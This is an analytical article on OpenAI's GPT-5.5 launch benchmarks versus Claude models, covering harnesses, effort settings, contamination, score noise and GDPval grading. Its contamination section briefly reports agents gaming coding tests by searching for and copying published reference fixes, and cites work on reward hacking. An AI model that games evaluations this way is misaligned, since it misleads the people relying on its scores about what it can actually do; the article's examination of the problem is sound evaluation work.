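# OpenAI's launch benchmarks for GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview

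## The models and how their tests are scored

GPT-5.5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. OpenAI published a launch table with it, a table of test scores that compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released a week earlier. Both models can work as agents. Given a task and a computer, they run commands, read the results and continue until they submit an answer. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. The trade magazine R&D World compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on the day GPT-5.5 launched. How reliable such comparisons are depends on who ran each test, what software they used and what limits they set.

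### The four models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a gated model, available only to selected organizations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company restricted access mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Organizations received access through Project Glasswing, a program to secure widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners (including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organizations.

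Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April and was available to any customer. Anthropic conceded at the launch that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*.

On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. GPT-5.5 Pro, a variant with extended reasoning, went only to the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans in ChatGPT. Neither model was yet in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. OpenAI said that API access required different safeguards and gave no date for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. The API release came the next day.

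| Model | Date (2026) | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Project Glasswing participants | $25 / $125 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Public | $5 / $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April; API 24 April | Paying subscribers, then API customers | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April; API 24 April | Higher ChatGPT plans, then API customers | $30 / $180 |

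Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. The price per token doesn't by itself determine the price of a task, because the number of tokens a task takes varies by model. Anthropic warned customers that Opus 4.7 splits text differently from its predecessor, so the same input can become up to 1.35 times as many tokens. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same work in Codex.

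These scores date from April 2026. Both companies have since released much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which appear in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted users can now buy Mythos 5.2 for about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

### One coding task, from instruction to score

Programs grade most of the coding tests in these tables. GDPval, a test of office and professional work, relies on human judges. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a typical coding test, and Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) print one of its tasks in full in *SWE-Bench Pro*. The task is to add Google Books as a fallback source of book details for Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every book. Open Library already fills gaps in its records with details from Amazon and a database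 called ISBNdb.

The instruction opens with a problem statement written like an ordinary feature request. A list of requirements follows, including that the code must log a warning and store nothing if Google Books returns more than one match for a book number. The last part gives the names, locations and outputs of the functions the model has to write, such as `stage_from_google_books`, which returns "True" when it has saved a record. The checker calls these functions by name, so a correct solution could fail if the model weren't given the names. When Deng and colleagues cut the instruction down to the problem statement alone, the score of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

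The model works on a copy of the project from before the human developers made the change. The copy is in a container, an isolated environment with everything the code needs to run. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context. The context is the record of instructions, commands and outputs that the model reads before each new step. In the Open Library task, the model might start with a command to search the project for the word "Amazon". The harness runs the search and returns the result. The model might then write a command to open one of the files, and it continues with edits and trial runs until it submits its work.

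Harnesses differ a good deal in the tools they give the model. SWE-agent, which Deng and colleagues used, has tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, has none of these. It passes the model's keystrokes to a single terminal window, so the model has to search, view and edit files through the terminal.

After the model submits its code, the checker runs tests hidden from the model. Some failed on the old code and should now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, which catches a new feature that breaks an old one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that in an earlier benchmark of the same design, a model solves a task only if every test passes. Under that rule, a model that connected Open Library to Google Books correctly, but saved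 the first of two matches when it should have saved none, would score the same as a model that did nothing.

The task also comes with a human-written reference fix, or gold patch. Scale AI ran the tests on that fix several times and dropped tasks where it did not pass consistently. This shows that at least one solution can pass, but other correct solutions may still fail. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

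The pass rate is the share of tasks whose result the checker accepts. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model solved 21, a pass rate of 58.33%, and one more solved task would have added 2.8 percentage points. The full Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Each task is worth 1.1 points, so a five-point lead is a difference of four or five tasks. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the same lead is a difference of about 37 tasks.

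### Effort, limits and repeated attempts

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. OpenAI ran its GPT models at "xhigh" for the launch table. Anthropic introduced a level of the same name with Opus 4.7, between "high" and "max", and tested Mythos Preview mostly at "max". The two companies' models may do different amounts of thinking at "xhigh".

The effort setting also affects some models' scores more than others'. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of the coding-software company Cursor reports testing GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at several effort levels on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, with restricted internet access. Opus 4.7 rose from 72.6% at low effort to 80.5% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed between 74% and 75% from medium to xhigh. On these figures, which model scores higher depends on the effort level chosen for Opus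 4.7.

Limits on time, money and hardware also affect scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 stops each task after a fixed time, and Anthropic points out that a model on a slow server completes fewer steps, however able it is. In the experiments described in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, computing resources alone made a 6-point difference on this test between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups. Terminal-Bench's developers later recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 and got fewer timeouts. Spending caps can matter even more. GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the main results of Deng and colleagues, but 25.9% in a second set of runs with a $2 cost limit.

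Scores also vary by chance, because a model given the same task twice may take a different route and fail where it succeeded before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and concluded that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

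The usual remedy is to run each task several times and average the results. If a model solves a task in three attempts out of five, the task counts as 0.6, and the score is the mean over all tasks. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times on each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, for 445 attempts in all. Averaging makes the score steadier without raising its expected value, as keeping the best of five attempts would. The note under OpenAI's launch table gives the reasoning effort but not the number of attempts.

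### Contamination, memorization and answer lookup

A high pass rate is evidence of skill only if the model worked out the answers. Three problems can undermine this evidence, and people often confuse them.

Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It does not necessarily change the model's score. Anthropic searched its training data for material from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. It then rewrote 100 questions so that they had different answers but were about as difficult. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, which would be unlikely if it had been relying on memorized answers.

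Memorization means that a model reproduces an answer from its training data instead of working it out. OpenAI found a clear case in GPT-5.2. OpenAI's testers used automated prompts that gave the model part of one sentence and the label of a task from SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro. The partial sentence was about a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 produced the reference fix, including a check for a missing password, although neither the label nor the partial sentence mentioned a password.

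Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic describes an attempt in which the model derived, built and tested its own solution, and only at the end seemed to recall the reference fix, reproducing its helper functions exactly. Whether that attempt shows skill or memory is a matter of judgment, and any count of memorized answers includes some judgments like this.

In answer lookup, an agent finds the reference fix during the test, either in the test environment or online, and copies it. Many coding tasks are bugs that somebody fixed years ago, and the fix is often still public. Jain describes an agent that had to repair a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq in its container, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that a fix existed and began searching for it.

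These problems need different remedies. A tester can guard against answer lookup by closing off the environment. In its runs for *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organization Epoch AI blocks the network and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human solution. This doesn't help if the model already learned the answer in training. The surest protection against contamination is to write new tasks and keep them private. To detect memorization, a tester can compare the model's code with the reference fix and look for more overlap than chance would explain. But answer lookup also produces close overlap, so the tester may not be able to tell from the finished code which of the two happened, and has to read the record of the agent's commands as well.

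### How a launch table comes together

A developer usually runs its own model and copies its rivals' scores from published sources. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview system card that it took competitors' scores from their developers' system cards or public leaderboards. The copying also shows in the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables. In its note on effort and testing conditions, which covers only the GPT models, OpenAI says it ran them in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

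Developers have good reasons for the practice. Running a rival's model on a dozen long tests is expensive, and a developer that did so could be accused of running it badly. Anthropic tried to reproduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's best earlier results on an altered version of Terminal-Bench, struggled, and left the figure out.

A developer that copies rivals' scores still has choices to make. If a rival has published no score, the developer enters a dash or sometimes an older model's score. OpenAI used Opus 4.6 scores in the Claude column for two of its rows on very long documents. It also left other companies' results out of a customer-service test because those companies, unlike OpenAI, had adjusted the prompts. For the MCP Atlas test, it used figures from Scale AI, a third party.

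Two numbers in the same row may therefore come from different harnesses, limits and numbers of attempts. Results for the previous pair of models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, show how much this can matter. In Anthropic's table, which uses each developer's own figure, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro by 57.7% to 53.4%. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran both models in Terminus-2, allowed 100 minutes per task and blocked known ways to look up answers. Opus 4.6 then led by 56.7% to 50.5%.

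The second result is not necessarily more accurate, because a common harness can put one company's models at a disadvantage. GPT models consistently did better in Codex than in a bare terminal. When CAIS moved GPT-5.4 to Codex, the model's score rose to 54.7%, still three points below the figure OpenAI had published.

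## What OpenAI's tables showed

OpenAI's announcement has a nine-row summary table near the top and detailed tables totaling 37 rows at the end. Twenty of the 37 rows have a score for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 is ahead on 12 of them and behind on eight. Scores in the table below are percentages, and leads are in percentage points.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Lead | In summary table |
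|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | Change code in real software projects | 58.6 | 64.3 | Opus 5.7 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 82.7 | 69.4 | GPT 13.3 | Yes |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | Office and professional work | 84.9 | 80.3 | GPT 4.6 | Yes |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Research in company filings | 60.0 | 64.4 | Opus 4.4 | No |
| OfficeQA Pro | Answer questions from long office documents | 54.1 | 43.6 | GPT 10.5 | No |
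| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 78.7 | 78.0 | GPT 0.7 | Yes |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 84.4 | 79.3 | GPT 5.1 | Yes |
| MCP Atlas | Multi-step tasks with outside software tools | 75.3 | 79.1 | Opus 3.8 | No |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Hard mathematics problems | 51.7 | 43.8 | GPT 7.9 | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest problems in the set | 35.4 | 22.9 | GPT 12.5 | Yes |
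| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.6 | 94.2 | Opus 0.6 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 41.4 | 46.9 | Opus 5.5 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same questions, with tools such as web search | 52.2 | 54.7 | Opus 2.5 | No |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known software flaws | 81.8 | 73.1 | GPT 8.7 | Yes |
| Graphwalks BFS, 256K tokens | Search outward through a network described in a long text | 73.7 | 76.9 | Opus 3.2 | No |
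| Graphwalks parents, 256K tokens | Find which points of the network lead to a given one | 90.1 | 93.6 | Opus 3.5 | No |
| MRCR v2, 128K–256K tokens | Pick the right one of eight similar passages | 87.5 | 59.2 | GPT 28.3 | No |
| MRCR v2, 512K–1M tokens | The same, in a longer text | 74.0 | 32.2 | GPT 41.8 | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a visual rule from a few examples | 95.0 | 93.5 | GPT 1.5 | No |
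| ARC-AGI-2 | A harder version | 85.0 | 75.8 | GPT 9.2 | No |

The win count is a weak summary of these results. Ten of the 20 rows are pairs from five families of tests, and the same model leads both rows in every pair. If each pair counts once, GPT-5.5 leads nine to six. Even if all 20 rows were unrelated, a 12-to-eight lead would prove little, because a fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

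Opus 4.7's largest lead is 5.7 points, on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.5 leads by more than that on eight rows. On some other rows, the models are nearly tied. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Opus 4.7's lead there comes to about one question. Opus 4.7's successor, Opus 4.8, does better on nearly every other test but later scored 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also gave scores for GPT-5.5 Pro on six of the 20 rows. Including Pro changes which model leads on only one of them, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 57.2%.

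### The summary table and the rows below it

None of the eight rows that Opus 4.7 leads is in the summary table. Seven of the nine summary rows have an Opus 4.7 score, and GPT-5.5 leads all seven. Seven rows drawn at random from the 20 with scores for both models would all have GPT-5.5 in front about 1% of the time.

The choice of rows matters most for coding. For the summary, OpenAI picked Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Expert-SWE, an internal test whose tasks would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. SWE-Bench Pro first appears later in the text, where OpenAI compares GPT-5.5's 58.6% with "previous models" and doesn't mention Claude. Opus 4.7's 64.3% appears only in the detailed tables, with an asterisk referring to the note on memorization. OpenAI handled FinanceAgent similarly. The text presents GPT-5.5's 60.0% as a strong result, while Opus 4.7's 64.4% appears only in the tables.

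Doubts about memorization could explain why OpenAI left SWE-Bench Pro out of the summary, but not why it left out the other seven rows, which include MCP Atlas and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI published all of these results and had no duty to present its losses first. But a reader who saw only the summary would have believed that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on every test the two had in common.

Fifteen of the 37 rows have a dash in the Claude column. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* said this limits how well the figures can be compared, citing Expert-SWE, where GPT-5.5 is compared only with its predecessor. Expert-SWE is an internal OpenAI test, as are two more of the blank rows, one on investment-banking models and one on hacking exercises. GPT-5.5 scored 1.2 to 4.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 on these three tests. The gains are evidence of progress at OpenAI, but they don't show how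 GPT-5.5 compares with Claude, and outsiders can't run the tests to find out.

Other blanks appear because OpenAI copied rivals' scores. OpenAI reported MRCR, its own long-text test, in eight length bands, but had Claude figures only for the two that Anthropic had published.

Copying also explains why two rows, the million-token Graphwalks rows left out of the table above, used Opus 4.6 scores. Anthropic had at first published only a combined Opus 4.7 score for texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. On the "parents" task, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.5 by 72.0% to 58.5%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, gave separate million-token scores for Opus 4.7. It scored 40.3% on the BFS task and 56.6% on the parents task, compared with GPT-5.5's 45.4% and 58.5%. Including these figures would add two GPT-5.5 leads and make the count 14 to eight.

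### Where the Claude scores came from

OpenAI named a source for its Claude figures in only one row, MCP Atlas. Most of the other Opus 4.7 scores can be traced to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), which has matching figures for 14 of the 20. A fifteenth score, 73.1% on CyberGym, matches the one in Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks*, which also gives the 73.8% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6.

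Anthropic got some of the matching figures from outside the company. Vals AI ran Opus 4.7 on FinanceAgent, a test it publishes. ARC-AGI belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which uses a private set of questions to keep comparisons between models fair. OpenAI labels both ARC-AGI rows "Verified".

OpenAI does not appear to have lowered the scores it copied. Anthropic's card gives two ARC-AGI-1 results for Opus 4.7, 92.0% at max effort and 93.5% at high effort, and OpenAI used the higher one. OpenAI's MCP Atlas score for Opus 4.7 is also higher than Anthropic's, at 79.1% against 77.3%, although both companies credit Scale AI. Its scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark are higher too, by 2.5 and 4.3 points. Scale AI changed its harness and regraded its leaderboard in April, so the two companies may have taken their figures at different times. With either figure, Opus 4.7 scores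 higher than GPT-5.5, which got 75.3%.

The settings for the Claude column vary by row. Anthropic ran most tests at max effort, while OpenAI's own models ran at xhigh. Vals AI used high effort for FinanceAgent. Anthropic turned off Opus 4.7's thinking for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and BrowseComp, having found that the model did slightly worse on BrowseComp with thinking on.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have scored Graphwalks differently. When the correct answer is an empty list, the published rule gives it zero, but Anthropic gives it full marks. Anthropic also reworded the BFS question to ask for points exactly a given number of steps away, where the original could mean any point up to that distance. OpenAI does not say whether it made the same changes. If it didn't, the scoring could account for part of Opus 4.7's lead of about three points on each Graphwalks row.

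For the remaining four rows (GDPval, the two FrontierMath rows and OfficeQA Pro), OpenAI names no source and Anthropic's card has no matching figure. On GDPval, Anthropic had published only a rating from GDPval-AA, a variant run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which cannot be converted into the 80.3% in OpenAI's table. GDPval is OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI most likely ran Opus 4.7 on it.

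FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, whose own results give some indirect support to OpenAI's 12.5-point lead on Tier 4. Epoch AI has since moved to a second version of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports a score of 32% for that model on the new version, against 59% for an OpenAI model released on 5 March 2026, when the GPT-5.4 generation came out. The test has changed, so the new scores don't correct the old ones, but they show an OpenAI model from before GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.7 on problems of this kind.

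### OfficeQA Pro and MRCR

Anthropic and OpenAI published conflicting scores for OfficeQA Pro, Databricks' test of questions about long business documents. Anthropic's card gives Opus 4.7 80.6%, while OpenAI's table gives it 43.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 42.9% and 18.1%. Yet the companies nearly agree on GPT-5.4, at 51.1% and 53.2%. Either OpenAI's set-up was much harder for its rivals' models than for its own, or Anthropic's was unusually favorable to Claude and Gemini.

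Databricks' results cast doubt on Opus 4.7's 80.6% score on OfficeQA Pro. In a statement Anthropic published at the model's launch, a Databricks executive said it made 21% fewer errors on the test than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's scores, 57.1% for Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Opus 4.7, would mean 55% fewer errors. Anthropic revised its OfficeQA Pro scores for Opus 4.7 on 4 May, in a one-line note that gives no reason.

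Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had set a record on the test with 50%. Databricks had already tested Opus 4.7, so the record implies that Opus 4.7 scored lower in Databricks' tests, which supports OpenAI's placing GPT-5.5 ahead. It doesn't confirm the size of the lead, because results on this test vary so much with the set-up. The Databricks announcement credited GPT-5.5 with 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4, while the scores in OpenAI's launch table, 54.1% and 53.2%, amount to a reduction of about 2%.

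The MRCR scores are undisputed, but the gaps between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are weaker evidence about the two companies than their size suggests. The test hides eight similar passages in a long conversation and asks for a particular one, such as the fourth poem on some subject. Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% in the shorter of the two length bands and 32.2% in the longer, against 87.5% and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, had scored higher than GPT-5.5 in both bands, at 91.9% and 78.3%. The largest gaps in OpenAI's table therefore come from a decline between two Claude models. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi writes that a likely reason is that Opus 4.6 reached its scores with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support.

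The same thing happened to a lesser degree on BrowseComp. Opus 4.6 had scored 83.7%, which would have cut GPT-5.5's lead from 5.1 points to 0.7. Opus 4.6 was still on sale, so customers with either kind of work could choose a Claude model that scored higher than the one in OpenAI's table.

### How much could be chance

GPT-5.5's leads on GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and CyberGym, and its deficit on SWE-Bench Pro, drew the most attention. Each of these tests has a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is the usual measure of how large such differences tend to be. For two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, on a test with n tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is

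SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the scores are 0.827 and 0.694. Their variances are about 0.0016 and 0.0024, and the square root of the sum gives a standard error of 0.063, or 6.3 points. The gap of 13.3 points is 2.1 standard errors. Researchers conventionally consider chance an unlikely explanation for a gap of about two standard errors or more, because two equally good models would differ by that much only about one time in 20.

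| Test | Tasks | Leader | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | GPT-5.5 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Opus 4.7 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | GPT-5.5 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

The GDPval row is based on the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, assuming those are the ones it used. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the lead is well within the range of chance. The lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more than twice as large in points as the one on SWE-Bench Pro, but the two are about equally strong as evidence because SWE-Bench Pro has eight times as many tasks. Only the CyberGym gap is far larger than the choice of tasks could produce.

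The same calculation can be done for other rows. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and if OpenAI used them all, Opus 4.7's lead without tools would be 3.9 standard errors. That is more standard errors than the lead on SWE-Bench Pro, which got much more attention.

The formula treats the two scores as independent, which is a rough approximation. Both models attempted the same tasks, and each is more likely to fail a task that the other failed. The gap between their scores depends only on the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. If GPT-5.5 solved every Terminal-Bench task that Opus 4.7 solved, plus about 12 more, the standard error would fall to 3.6 points, and the same gap would be 3.7 standard errors. The true figure is probably between 2.1 and 3.7 standard errors, and calculating it would require task-by-task results for both models.

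The formula also ignores repeated attempts. Anthropic averaged five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, so its scores vary less by chance than the formula assumes. Both simplifications make the gaps look more likely to be due to chance than they are.

Running more tasks does not average out differences in test set-up, and these can matter even on CyberGym, where the gap is the least likely of the four to be due to chance. Before Opus 4.7 launched, Anthropic changed some parameters of its CyberGym harness to get more out of its models, and Opus 4.6's score rose from 66.6% to 73.8%. That 7.2-point rise is nearly as large as GPT-5.5's 8.7-point lead over Opus 4.7, and a standard error of 1.5 points does not account for such changes.

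## GDPval: professionals compare the work products

Of the four gaps, GPT-5.5's lead on GDPval is the easiest to attribute to chance. It also rests on a different kind of evidence. Graders compare a model's work with a professional's, because no program can reliably tell which of two sales presentations is better.

### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI chose the occupations by their weight in the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). It took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of gross domestic product, and within each sector it picked the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. This gave it 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers.

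People from these occupations wrote the tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and supplied a finished version of the work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

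Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the 220 tasks, which is for audio and video technicians. The model has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan showing how each venue on a band's tour should set up the stage. The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces, so each microphone's signal must go to both the earpieces and the venue's sound desk. The drummer also sings, but has no earpiece and needs a floor speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The model must deliver a PDF with icons for all this equipment, numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top, and the floor speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right. A grader can check the numbering against the request, but needs professional judgment to decide whether a stage crew could work from the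 plan.

The graders come from the same occupation as the task's writer. A grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranks the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results in the 2025 paper, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

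The graders aren't told which model they are looking at, but they can sometimes guess. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Graders also disagree with each other. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two graders who picked the model or the professional at random would agree 50% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed a sample of GPT-5's losing work to other experts, the experts preferred the model's version to the professional's in 23% of the new ratings.

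### What 84.9% measures

OpenAI's headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as better than the professional's or as good:

wins-or-ties rate = (W + T) / (W + T + L)

W is the number of comparisons the model won, T the number it tied and L the number it lost. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 82.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 80.3% for Opus 4.7.

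The 84.9% is therefore how often GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional, not how often it beat Opus 4.7. Readers can infer little about the latter from the two models' scores. Suppose each score came from one comparison per task. Then both models must have matched or beaten the professional on at least 65.2% of the tasks, since 84.9 plus 80.3 is 165.2. Both get full credit on those tasks, however much better one model's work was.

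The score also treats a tie as a full win. Two models can have the same total and be quite different, like the invented models A and B in this table:

| Model | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Wins or ties (%) | With ties as half-wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 70 | 14 | 16 | 84 | 77 |
| B (invented) | 40 | 44 | 16 | 84 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 29.1 | 70.9 | 60.4 |
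| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0 | 14.1 | 25.9 | 74.1 | 67.1 |

Model A usually does better work than the professional, while B more often only matches it. The lower two rows are real and come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which listed clear wins separately. GPT-5.2 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 3.2 points on the headline score but by 10.2 on clear wins. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 gives only the combined figure for wins and ties. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points on that figure, but it could have a larger lead in clear wins, or it could trail.

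### Why the dearer model may have scored lower

GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5 and scored 2.6 points lower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* shows that the previous Pro model also scored lower than the standard one, at 82.0% versus 83.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* noted that result too.

Neither gap is large enough to show that Pro does worse work. The 2.6-point gap is less than one standard error on 220 tasks. If the two versions were equally good in both generations, Pro would still have about a one-in-four chance of scoring lower both times. Pro may also have turned ties into both wins and losses. GPT-5.2 Pro's tie rate was 7 points lower than GPT-5.2's. A model that turned some ties into clear wins and slightly more into losses would produce more outstanding work but get a lower score.

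Still, extra computing brought no visible gain on GDPval, while on BrowseComp, the web-search test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.5. This is possibly because longer reasoning does little to fix the faults that lose comparisons on office work. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. However, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, did better on GDPval at higher reasoning effort, which counts against this explanation. These figures give a buyer no reason to pay for Pro, and a test that barely separates GPT-5.5 from Pro is a weak basis for ranking two companies a few points apart.

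### Who graded Opus 4.7

OpenAI did not say who graded the work of Opus 4.7 or any other model in its GPT-5.5 launch announcement. It did not identify the graders in its GPT-5.4 announcement either, though it had credited "expert human judges" for GPT-5.2.

The answer matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, built on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two human experts. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that language models tend to favor their own answers. They recommend human graders and don't consider the automated one a full substitute.

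Human grading was possible in the week between the two launches, but repeating the 2025 procedure of 1,980 comparisons, each taking an hour or more, would have kept about 50 experts busy full-time for that week. OpenAI may have used fewer comparisons, or its automated grader.

OpenAI also did not explain how it ran Opus 4.7. For the 2025 paper, its researchers used Claude through Anthropic's own app so that the model had Anthropic's tools for creating files. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a code tool and a set of preinstalled software libraries. Such choices can change the score by as much as the gap in question. Prompting GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check the layout before submitting raised its win rate by 5 points.

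The first published results are some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI designed the test to suit its own models. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first with 47.6% wins or ties, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. Graders particularly liked the look of Claude's documents and slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

### GDPval-AA and the reversed order

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' variant, uses the 220 public tasks. Every model works in the same harness, Stirrup, with a command line and web access. An AI model, rather than a human, grades the results. In the version in use in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' work and declared a win, a loss or a tie, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The judge came from a competitor of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

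The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system that originated in chess. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. For a model with rating R₁ against one with rating R₂, the expected share of wins, with ties as half-wins, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had these ratings on 29 April, six days after GPT-5.5's release:

| Model and setting | GDPval-AA rating | Uncertainty range | OpenAI's GDPval score (%) |
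|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 1777 | 1746–1812 | 84.9 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 1753 | 1712–1793 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 1674 | 1640–1706 | 83.0 |

GPT-5.5 leads in both columns. Its 24-point lead over Opus 4.7 on GDPval-AA corresponds to an expected win rate of 53%, and the two models' ranges overlap widely. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 rank in opposite order in the two columns. GPT-5.4 leads by 2.7 points in OpenAI's figures, but Opus 4.7 leads by 79 points on GDPval-AA, an expected win rate of 61%, and their ranges don't overlap.

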